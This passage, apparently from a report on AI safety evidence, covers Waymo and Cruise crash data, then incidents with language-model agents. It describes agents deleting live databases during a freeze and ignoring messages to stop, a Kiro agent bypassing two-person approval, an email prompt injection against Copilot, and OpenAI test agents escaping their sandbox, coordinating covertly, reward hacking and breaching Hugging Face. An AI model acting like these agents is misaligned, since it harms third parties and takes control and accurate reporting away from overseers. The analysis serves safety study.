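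The weight z starts near 0 and rises towards 1 as local miles accumulate. This is a sensible way to set a price before there is much local evidence, but it is less reassuring as a safety argument, because the early estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption that the new city resembles the old ones.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, which Google's parent company Alphabet owns, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat and has the longest published record of such driving. The latest major peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), covers 56.7 million miles and divides crashes into eleven types. It calculates human crash rates from police reports and miles driven. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo had 96 percent fewer of these with a reported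 injury (95 percent confidence interval, 87 to 99 percent).

Waymo has since extended the comparison on its own website to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026. These newer figures have not been through the same peer review:

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
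| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The intervals here are based on the numbers of Waymo crashes, about 183, 80 and 3, and treat the human rates as exact. Those rates are not exact, so the true uncertainty is larger. The human benchmark covers passenger vehicles in the same cities, excludes freeways and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. It also includes an upward correction to the injury rate, because an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without that correction, the 82 percent reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent.

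The choice of benchmark matters more when comparing cities. Waymo's injury rate varies only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, but the rate for human drivers ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's reduction therefore looks much larger in San Francisco (90 percent) than in Phoenix (71 percent), even though its cars had slightly more injury crashes per mile in San Francisco.

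Waymo reports a 100 percent reduction in serious-injury crashes in three places where it has had none. The rule of three shows how differently those clean records should count:

| Location | Waymo's miles (millions) | Human serious-injury crashes per million miles | Upper 95% limit for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

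The evidence is strong in Los Angeles and barely sufficient in Austin. In Atlanta, a fleet no better than the human benchmark would have had about a 15 percent chance of the same clean record.

The evidence on deaths is weaker still. Even with no deaths, 271.3 million miles would give an upper limit of 1.11 deaths per 100 million miles, just above the rate for human drivers that Kalra and Paddock used. But there have been fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars. In one, in San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. The Waymo was not to blame, but a comparison that includes human drivers' crashes regardless of fault has to include this one too.

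Waymo's staff wrote the main studies, so outside checks are important. TechSpot reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, found that Waymo's cars crashed 68 percent less often than human drivers. Waymo's studies found a larger reduction, though they measured different outcomes. In Austin, where Waymo was still testing and had driven few miles, its crash rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers.

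Another objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes old cars without modern safety equipment. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles that also compared Waymo with recent cars that have driver-assistance systems. Waymo had 90 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than those cars and 92 percent fewer than all drivers, so the age of other people's cars explains little of the difference. A sober, attentive driver in a new car might still come much closer to Waymo's rate.

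The mix of crashes has also changed. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) examines this subject for driverless cars in general. On Waymo's figures, rear-end collisions fell by only 48 percent. They make up about 17 percent of the injury crashes expected from human drivers but 48 percent of Waymo's. A safety engineer would probably try to reduce these collisions next.

These results apply to Waymo, not to driverless cars in general. TechSpot notes that American companies must report their crashes but don't have to disclose their mileage, so outsiders often cannot calculate a crash rate. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) had to divide incidents from several jurisdictions by miles driven in California alone, and warned against drawing strong conclusions from the result.

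### When the safe response is the wrong one

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries. Engineers hired by Cruise found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and had not detected that she was under the car.

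Pulling over is normally good practice after a minor collision, because a stationary car in a traffic lane is a hazard. In ISO 21448, a response like this is a *fallback*, which should bring the car to a lower-risk state called a *minimal risk condition*. Cruise's fallback depended on the assumption that the space under the car was clear, but the woman was there and the software had lost track of her. She would have been safer if the car had stayed where it had stopped, whereas the car in Tempe had failed to act soon enough.

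California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because, regulators said, the company had not been open with them about the dragging. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. An average crash rate would have been little help in predicting this accident, which required two collisions in quick succession and a victim in a place the software did not check.

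On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and Waymo said they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind. Cars waiting in the road added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service.

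Remote staff are an effective safeguard as long as cars need help at different times. Suppose they can answer 40 requests a minute and normally receive 10. If a power cut raises this to 100, the queue grows by 60 a minute, leaving 600 cars waiting after ten minutes. The rule of three assumes that accidents happen independently, but cars that share software and a control room can all get into trouble for the same reason at the same time. Two hundred million ordinary miles include very few citywide power cuts, so they provide little evidence about how the fleet behaves in one.

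## Language-model agents on live computer systems, from 2023

A language-model agent can affect the world through any program or account it can reach, which may include a company's files, its e-mail and other companies' computers, whereas a driverless car can do so only by moving. In February 2023, a journalist tried for two hours to steer Microsoft's Bing chatbot back to ordinary search while it declared its love for him, but he could close the window at any time. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a founder's live database, and he found out only afterwards. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compare the two cases in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* and conclude that they differ in how much the system could do between human decisions.

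### The loop

A language model by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by placing it inside an ordinary program, often called a harness, that can run commands. Suppose a company asks an agent to delete old test records from a database. The work goes round a loop:

1. The harness puts together a text containing the developer's instructions, the user's request, a list of available tools and a record of what has happened so far.
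2. The model reads this text and continues it. It may write out some reasoning first. Then it either requests a tool, for instance to list the tables in the database, or reports that the job is finished.
3. The harness runs the requested command on the real computer.
4. The harness adds the result to the text, and the loop starts again.

An agent may repeat its cycle of steps hundreds of times on a long job. The job ends when the model signals that it has finished, when the job reaches its limit on computing time, or when somebody stops the program.

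The model receives its instructions and its information about the world in the same text. If it mistakes the live database for the test copy in one round, the mistake stays in the text and later rounds build on it. But the model can change the database only through commands that the harness runs, so a harness that blocks the deletion of live records protects them whatever the model writes.

### How a wrong choice becomes damage

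An agent's wrong choice does little harm if the agent has no means of carrying it out. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists four things that combine with a model's behaviour to produce consequences: credentials, tools, untrusted text and delegated authority.

A coding agent from Cursor was doing a routine job in a test area for a firm called PocketOS when it used a *credential* (a password or digital key that gives access to an account) issued for managing internet domains. The credential also allowed its holder to delete live data, which was not apparent from its purpose. According to Wang and colleagues, the agent deleted the firm's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. Like Wiener's driver, who hits the wall before he can react, the people at PocketOS had no time to intervene.

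An agent's choice of command can make a mistake permanent. Google's Antigravity agent deleted a whole section of a user's drive while clearing one project's temporary files. It used a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

Untrusted text is a problem because a model cannot reliably tell instructions from information. In June 2025, researchers showed that an e-mail containing a sentence written to look like an instruction could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send out private data without the user clicking on the message. Such an attack would be deliberate misuse, but an agent could also follow a sentence that nobody meant as an instruction.

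Delegated authority is a person's standing in an organisation, passed on to an agent. In December 2025, an engineer assigned Amazon's Kiro agent to fix a bug, and the agent inherited the engineer's access. Two people normally had to approve changes to live systems, but this access let the agent bypass the rule. It deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working on, and one of Amazon's cloud services in mainland China was down for about 13 hours.

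A company can change each of these without modifying the model. If the key had covered only domains, Cursor's agent could have made the same wrong choice and received an error message.

### A freeze that existed only as text

The Replit deletion is the simplest of the well-known cases, because the agent used access that it was supposed to have. Its task was to help the founder write software. He had declared a freeze on changes and repeated it several times, but the agent ran destructive commands on the live system and deleted the business's production database. The founder learned of this only afterwards. In its report, the agent wrote that it had acted "without permission during an active code and action freeze".

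That sentence shows that the freeze was still in the text the model was reading when it wrote the report, but it doesn't explain why the model ran the commands. Wang and colleagues offer a system-level explanation. In their account, the model weighs a prohibition typed into a conversation against other requests, and the agent can still violate it.

The founder put his freeze in the text that the model reads. A freeze in the harness or in the database's permissions would have blocked the command even after the model had chosen it. AECL made a similar decision when it replaced the Therac-20's interlocks with software checks. An instruction to a language model offers even less assurance than a software check, which at least does the same thing each time under the same conditions.

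Trying to stop an agent by messaging it can fail too. A director of alignment research at Meta watched an agent built on OpenClaw, a program for running personal agents, start deleting the contents of her inbox. She used her phone to send it several commands to stop, but it continued. By the time she got to her computer and ended the program, the agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 e-mails.

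### Tests connected to real systems

In the Replit case, everybody knew the agent was working on a live system. Anthropic disclosed a different kind of failure on 30 July 2026. Two of its Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, and a model it used internally had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests that went back to April. Anadolu Agency's report attributes the break-ins to errors in how the tests were configured. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

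An agent that attacks a computer during such a test is doing what the testers asked. The testers' mistake was to treat an open environment as a closed one. Before a run, they can check for this mistake by trying to reach an outside address from inside the test environment, and cancel the run if anything answers. This check is much less effective against agents that look for a way out.

### The Hugging Face breach

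In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gives its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards that its customers' models have, to measure the most the models could do. An internal research model was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest.

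The test's developers estimate that the specified weakness cannot be exploited in 30 to 40 percent of the target programs, which makes those tasks impossible to solve. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, but the agents found ways to leave messages for one another and get online. On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. From 11 to 13 July, the agents used these credentials and several unknown flaws to get into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran commands on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

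Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, before anyone had publicly connected the intrusion with OpenAI. It reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with Hugging Face's public models and datasets. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about its own systems on 19 July, six days after the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI staff then asked Hugging Face to cancel the exposed credentials and learned that it had already done so. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI found out through this exchange that it was responsible.

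Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI could have found out much earlier. Agents in training had begun leaving one another notes on 12 May, and an internal team noticed some of this in late May. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an improvised message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July, the agents' activity brought down the service they were using. OpenAI closed the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July, much as AECL had put its machine back into use after fixing the fault it knew about. A new message board appeared a day after the restart.

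OpenAI names several causes. Complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and the training reinforced it. This was reward hacking on a larger scale than forged accuracy figures. The agents also rarely gave up on tasks that looked impossible. OpenAI believes that the messages began as an extension of the agents' training to work together, and the agents adopted one another's goals. Finally, the company had not applied its usual safeguards to the test. It later found that the instructions and harness it uses for ChatGPT could make models' attacks on the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundred times rarer. It also estimates that its system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Both results come from OpenAI's own tests after the event, when it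 knew what to look for.

| | Replit | Anthropic's tests | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Help write software during a freeze on changes | Cybersecurity tests | Cybersecurity tests, many of them impossible |
| Action | Deleted the live database | Broke into real organisations | Left the test environment and broke into another company |
| Harm | Loss of a company's live data | Three organisations breached, and a malicious package run on 15 systems | Internal data and credentials exposed |
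| Detection | The founder found out afterwards | Anthropic disclosed it in July, though the tests went back to April | Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and OpenAI connected it with its agents a week later |
| Stated cause | The freeze was only an instruction | Wrongly configured tests | Reward hacking, persistence, agents influencing one another and missing safeguards |

### What seemed to drive the agents

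OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which both study AI risks, examine the agents' records for six days. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had over 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning. About 1,200 agents had used the main message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

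METR found that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, but the published description of the test led them to expect that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it and fail them for not using the specified weakness. They therefore devoted much of their work on the message board to finding a way to fool the scorer, and some hoped that Hugging Face's files would contain clues. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how flags were obtained, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting them on the first evening.

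METR had a model sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Reason in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
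| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Looking for information about the scorer was the main reason for about 60 of them, and looking for solutions or other agents' records was the main reason for about 30. OpenAI emphasizes the search for solutions more. The disagreement may be small, since METR says the two reasons were often hard to tell apart and that it did not have time to check the sorting carefully.

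Self-preservation explains little of this. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to crash their own runs or ruin their own tasks, because the results would be useful to the others. One told another to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". The transcripts also contain excited exclamations and talk of helping "peers". This language is evidence of what the models' reasoning referred to before they acted, and investigators can use it to predict what similar models might do. Models learn such phrases from human writing, so the phrases are not evidence that the agents felt excited or loyal.

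METR's conclusions have some unusual weaknesses. Most transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the researchers relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that the researchers did not notice for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. At least 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, though only in small and obvious trials as far as METR could see. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. The general picture is probably right, because the messages and the transcripts support each other, but the counts are less dependable.

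### Whether it was an accident

Willison calls the breach an "accidental attack". OpenAI describes the agents' actions as "unintended" and a by-product of their attempts to solve the test. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The article also suggests that the models may not have considered their actions cheating.

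METR's later evidence contradicts that last suggestion. In the transcripts it examined, agents often wrote that their actions were outside their task. One reasoned that the user had authorised an attack only on the target server. Even so, more than 90 percent of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours joined in quickly. A few refused, and one vetoed a plan to e-mail the owner of a dataset because the plan was manipulative. METR found between three and six agents that considered telling a human about the activity, but none that tried to.

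The breach was an accident in the sense used here, because nobody who used the agents, including OpenAI's staff, wanted it. Shah and colleagues would probably classify it as misalignment, because the agents noted in their reasoning that the developers had not authorised the attack. It would then not be an accident in Grey and Segerie's narrow sense. Critics of the word "accident" also have a point here, since OpenAI had seven weeks of warnings. These judgements are compatible because they use different criteria.

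The agents' persistence matters more for safety than the choice of word. Suppose that any one attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past a safeguard. An agent that runs into it once by mistake will get through 0.1 percent of the time. But if 700 agents each make ten different attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.999^7,000 ≈ 0.999

If the agents can talk to one another, one that gets past a safeguard can tell the others how. A safeguard that is good enough for accidents like the one at Replit, in which an agent takes a wrong step that happens to be open to it, can therefore be almost useless against agents that search for gaps. OpenAI's technical report accordingly calls for safeguards that are independent of one another, which would make each attempt less likely to succeed. OpenAI also plans to train models to stop when a task is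 broken, which would reduce the number of attempts.

### Ten runs in 122

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or 8.2 percent. This count gives a better idea of how often agents exceed their authority than the Hugging Face breach, which was a single event.

With so few runs, the true rate could be a good deal higher or lower. A standard way to calculate the range is the Wilson interval, where p is the observed share, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence:

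(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.082 and n = 122, this becomes:

(0.0977 ± 0.0512) ÷ 1.0315, or about 4.5 to 14.4 percent

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, meaning that an unsanctioned action in one run does not make one more likely in another. Repeated runs of the same model on similar tasks may not be independent. If the 122 runs contained only as much information as 40 independent ones, the interval would widen to about 3 to 21 percent.

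In the Hugging Face records, about 700 of the 1,200 agents on the message board, or 58 percent, joined the attack. They were reading one another's messages, and most of them joined after a few had succeeded, so their decisions were not independent. A confidence interval that assumes independence would run from about 56 to 61 percent, which is far too narrow, because another 1,200 agents in another week might have produced no attack.

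The institute's figure also does not apply to ordinary use. Its agents had internet access, and the classifiers that block dangerous activity were off. An office agent with its safeguards on might have a much lower rate. But companies run many agents. At one unsanctioned action per 10,000 runs, a company with a million monthly runs would have 100 such actions a month, though most might do no harm.

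### Harm that happened and harm that somebody demonstrated

Kumar and colleagues have tried to gather the public record of such events in their Agent Incident Registry, which contains 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, from incident databases to court records, and found 602 candidates, of which 115 were duplicates. Each record needs a source and a supporting quotation. The registry also covers robots and vehicles, and cases in which a person acted on an AI system's output.

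The most useful distinction in the registry is between *realised harm*, where something bad actually happened to somebody, and *demonstrated capability*, where a researcher showed that it could. The Replit deletion is in the first group. The e-mail that could extract data from Copilot is in the second, because no customer is known to have lost anything. The two groups become public in different ways:

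| How the event came to light | Records | Realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| An attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| A failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| A weakness that somebody reported responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| A research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Of the 487 records, 184 (38 percent) involve realised harm. This share does not measure how often agent failures cause harm, because it also depends on how many harmless demonstrations researchers publish. Another 200 such demonstrations next year would lower it to 27 percent, even if agents were no safer.

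Autonomy may well make agents more dangerous, but the same problem keeps these records from showing whether it does. Among the 336 records in which a generative system (one that produces text or other content, as a language model does) itself took the action, harm occurred in 8 percent of cases where the system was only an assistant and in 54 percent where it was fully autonomous. But the records on assistants are mostly reports of weaknesses and demonstrations, which hardly ever involve harm. Among failures with no attacker, all 4 involving assistants caused harm, as did 13 of the 16 involving fully autonomous systems.

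Only 38 of the 336 records describe failures with no attacker, which are the closest match to accidents, and 34 of those involved realised harm. Tests of agents can easily miss such failures. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a well-known set of 1,054 test cases, and found that an attacker's text triggers every case, so an agent could pass them all and still delete a database during a freeze.

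One person assigned or settled all the original labels, and a second person could see those labels when checking them, so the level of agreement between independent coders is unknown. A single website supplied 75 of the 336 records, and excluding it raises the share with realised harm from 24 to 31 percent. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which is a reason for some caution about which events they collected, though they publish their data and warn against using the counts as rates.

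### What people could still do when an agent failed

Wang and colleagues examined a partly overlapping set of events but asked what the people involved could know, stop or undo. They started with 3,754 records in two public databases, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, and kept 695 in which a deployed agent had failed while dealing with people. Two of the researchers read 200 of these, wrote down what had gone wrong in each, and grouped the descriptions into types. They revised the types more than sixteen times and ended up with twelve.

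The failure types cover three stages. Some failures occur while the agent is working, such as going beyond what the user asked. Others concern what happens after an error, such as leaving no time to intervene. The rest develop over months, as when an agent keeps permissions it no longer needs. One incident can belong to several types. Two coders then labelled 139 incidents independently. Their agreement was between 0.74 and 0.93 for the types and 0.95 for the agent's level of autonomy, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

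All twelve types occurred both when a person took part in each step and when the agent worked alone, but they took different forms. A chatbot that goes beyond its instructions may produce a picture the user didn't want. When a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, it bought a dozen for about $31 with his card. Wang and colleagues found the largest difference in failures that people could see but had no time to stop, which made up 6 of 453 incidents at low autonomy and 54 of 242 at high autonomy. They do not draw conclusions from such differences, because the databases contain only what somebody reported. Still, we would expect this difference from the loop, since an agent that works alone may run hundreds of commands before anyone looks.

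The study defines an agent very broadly. Its 695 incidents include false news stories from ChatGPT, recordings by Amazon's Alexa and a fatal crash with Tesla's Autopilot, so the totals are weak evidence about language models that operate computers. Wang and colleagues also checked 280 of the 2,775 records they had left out and found that 23 belonged in the study, which suggests that about 230 did in all. All 23 fit the existing types, so the list of types is more complete than the counts.

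Wang and colleagues conclude that neither lower autonomy nor a requirement for human approval is enough to prevent these failures. Their best example is Kiro, which used an engineer's access to get around an approval rule. This shows that approval can fail, but not how often it works. If an agent asks to delete a database and somebody clicks "no", there is no incident to report. Kumar and colleagues found that the sources for 390 of their 487 records did not describe how any safeguard had performed. To find out whether approval prevents accidents, companies would have to record the dangerous commands that people refused as well as the ones that went through.

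## What recorded incidents can say about catastrophic accidents

Public databases list thousands of AI incidents, none of which is a society-wide catastrophe. Knowing how people compile these lists helps in judging whether the small accidents make a very large one more likely.

A non-profit organisation runs the AI Incident Database, where the numbering had reached 1,828 by mid-November 2026. Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide whether to include it. They define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). One incident often has several press reports. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives 5,499 reports for 1,366 incidents in March 2026, or about four each. Incident 1828 came from an account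 published by the victim, a research organisation called Epoch AI. In late October, agents in tests run by a firm called Trajectory Labs had tried to exploit weaknesses in Epoch's website.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which listed about 19,533 cases on 1 December 2026. It uses language models to sort news stories into incidents, where harm has happened, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The hazards that day included a forecast that advanced AI might wipe out the value of property and gold, and a plan to put a data centre in orbit. One entry labelled as an incident combined real attacks on Canadian government networks with a British test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network.

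People compile a third list, AIAAIC, by hand from public sources, and Kumar and colleagues note that it covers controversies as well as incidents.

All three lists mix accidents with misuse. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts the 148 incidents added to the AI Incident Database from May to July. Scams, political influence operations and sexual images account for 64. Only 18 involve robots, vehicles and other physical systems, and 11 involve agents or cybersecurity, including some deliberate attacks.

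### Why a rising count is not a rising rate

The number of records depends on three things:

records = uses × accidents per use × share of accidents that somebody records

Suppose that companies give agents five times as many jobs this year as last year. The agents become twice as safe, and journalists become twice as interested:

| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 10 million | 50 million |
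| Accidents per job | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Accidents | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Share recorded | 2% | 4% |
| Records | 20 | 100 |

The number of recorded incidents has grown fivefold while the risk per job has halved. The total number of accidents has also risen, which matters to the people they hurt. With different numbers, the risk per job could rise while recorded incidents fell.

For Waymo's cars, miles driven give the first quantity in the formula. The number of jobs that agents do isn't public, so nobody can turn the databases' counts into a rate. The OECD points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This is a useful correction to the rising total, but it measures incidents against news stories rather than use, so more stories about stock prices would also lower the share.

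The share of incidents that gets recorded also varies by place. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study that compares incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, warns that databases built on press coverage miss unreported cases and over-represent those involving large companies in the English-speaking world. Where an editor chooses to look can also change the totals. The AI Incident Database added 109 incidents from February to April and 148 in the next three months. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of faked videos around an election there and searched back through the local press. Those 15 account for more than a third of the increase of 39. Other incidents added were years old, such as a failure of Google's earthquake alerts in February 2023. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*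 (2025) therefore warns that the figures for past years keep changing.

Near misses are the hardest cases to collect. The AI Incident Database accepts them, but someone who knows about one has to report it. OpenAI's staff saw agents using an improvised message board weeks before the Hugging Face breach, and outsiders learned of this only because the breach followed. American aviation has long had a voluntary reporting system for near misses, run by NASA. Its reports are valuable for finding out what can go wrong, but Kumar and colleagues note that NASA says they cannot be used to estimate how often events happen or whether they are becoming more common.

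Compulsory reports would help more. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can collect full data on their own systems, while outsiders see what the press has found or someone has volunteered. Two laws now oblige developers to share some of it:

- **European Union.** Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, do not apply yet.
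- **California.** Since January 2026, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

California's definition covers a loss of control that injures or kills someone. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody and happened during a test, so it is debatable whether the reporting duty would apply. The state keeps the reports confidential and will publish only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027. For now, the public lists depend mainly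 on press reports.

### From a first failure to a catastrophe

Even a perfect list of accidents would not show how a small one becomes a disaster. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) divide that process into steps and insist that each needs its own evidence. The four main steps are that something fails, the effects spread, people do not manage to stop them, and the survivors lose the means to recover. The last step separates a terrible but temporary disaster from human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation.

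The probability of the whole chain is a product:

P(first failure) × P(spread, given a failure) × P(failed intervention, given spread) × P(no recovery, given all of these)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 10,000 serious AI failures a year, that one in 100 spreads beyond the organisation where it began, and that people fail to contain one in 100 of those. That gives one uncontained failure a year. If one in ten uncontained failures left people unable to recover, the world could expect a permanent catastrophe about once a decade, but if the figure were one in a million, it could expect one about once in a million years. More accurate counts of initial failures would be useful for other purposes, but they would not settle the argument about how likely such a catastrophe is.

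The evidence gets thinner along the chain:

| Link | Recorded events | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| First failure | Many, from the Therac-25 to the Replit deletion | How often failures happen per use |
| Spread | The Flash Crash moved from futures to shares, and about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face | Spread through power, food and communications together |
| Failed intervention | OpenAI's alert about the breach came six days late, and an agent ignored messages telling it to stop deleting e-mails | A harmful process that nobody can stop for months |
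| Loss of the means to recover | Permanent losses on a small scale, such as those e-mails | Permanent loss for a whole society |

Sienicki and Sienicki also cite mathematical models of how failures spread, in which two networks that depend on each other, such as electricity and communications, are more fragile than either would be alone. They caution that a real power grid has emergency procedures and alternative suppliers, so applying the models to one requires facts about that grid.

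They grant that switching a system off is often practical and effective. It works when somebody notices the danger in time, can reach the parts responsible, and can stop them without causing something worse. OpenAI did not meet the first condition in July, because it did not know that its agents were inside another company. A hospital that could no longer admit patients without its agents might not meet the third.

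No recorded AI accident supports the last link, and an incident database could never contain an extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki do not claim that extinction is likely. They note that people have survived enormous disasters, which does not guarantee that they would recover from the next one or suggest that they would not. Anyone who claims that a loss would be permanent has to explain why the survivors could never rebuild, not just say that the disaster would be very bad.

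The chain also leaves out a slower route, in which institutions hand over decisions to machines until people can no longer take them back. There might be no single event that marks this change, so databases organised around incidents would be a poor way to detect it.

### Three safeguards and one shared cause

Designers usually add safeguards at several points in the chain of events that leads to an accident. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that the number of safeguards is less informative than what they depend on. A standard calculation from reliability engineering quantifies the difference.

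Suppose that a dangerous command has to get past three safeguards, each of which fails 1 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or once in a million demands

Now suppose that 5 percent of each safeguard's failures come from a single cause that disables all three at once. That cause strikes with probability:

0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005

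The other 95 percent of failures remain independent, and they coincide with probability:

0.0095 × 0.0095 × 0.0095 ≈ 0.0000009

Together these come to about 0.0005, or one failure in 2,000 demands. A small shared cause makes the combination 500 times more likely to fail.

Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would leave the figure at about one in 2,000. Making all three safeguards ten times more reliable, with the shared part still at 5 percent, would improve it to one in 20,000. Cutting the shared part to 0.5 percent, with the safeguards' reliability unchanged, would have the same effect and may be much cheaper.

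PocketOS had a shared cause of this kind, since one credential gave access to both its database and its backups. The same problem could arise if a company used three copies of one language model, one to do a job, one to watch for dangerous commands and one to review the logs. A sentence that misled the first copy might well mislead the others. The 5 percent figure is only an illustration, since there is no good public estimate of how often such copies fail together.

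Many organisations now build on the same few models, so a fault can also affect all of them at once. Suppose 100 companies use agents based on one model, and each company has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious failure each day. Over 1,000 days, the expected total is 100 failures, whether or not the failures are connected. If the failures are independent, there is one about every ten days, and the chance that ten companies fail on any given day is about 1 in 60 quadrillion. If they all come from one shared cause, such as a faulty update, all 100 companies fail on the same day, once every 1,000 days on average.

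In the second case, there is a 37 percent chance that nothing at all happens in the first 1,000 days:

0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37

The companies would then have 100,000 days of operation between them without a failure. But because they have in effect run the same experiment 100 times, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 3 in 1,000, not below 3 in 100,000 as it would if the days were all independent. A clean record across many users of one model is therefore much weaker evidence than the total number of days suggests, especially about the chance that all of their systems fail at once.

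### The false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations between the two countries were very bad, and a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner weeks earlier. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty in a bunker near Moscow, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors, and he reported a false alarm.

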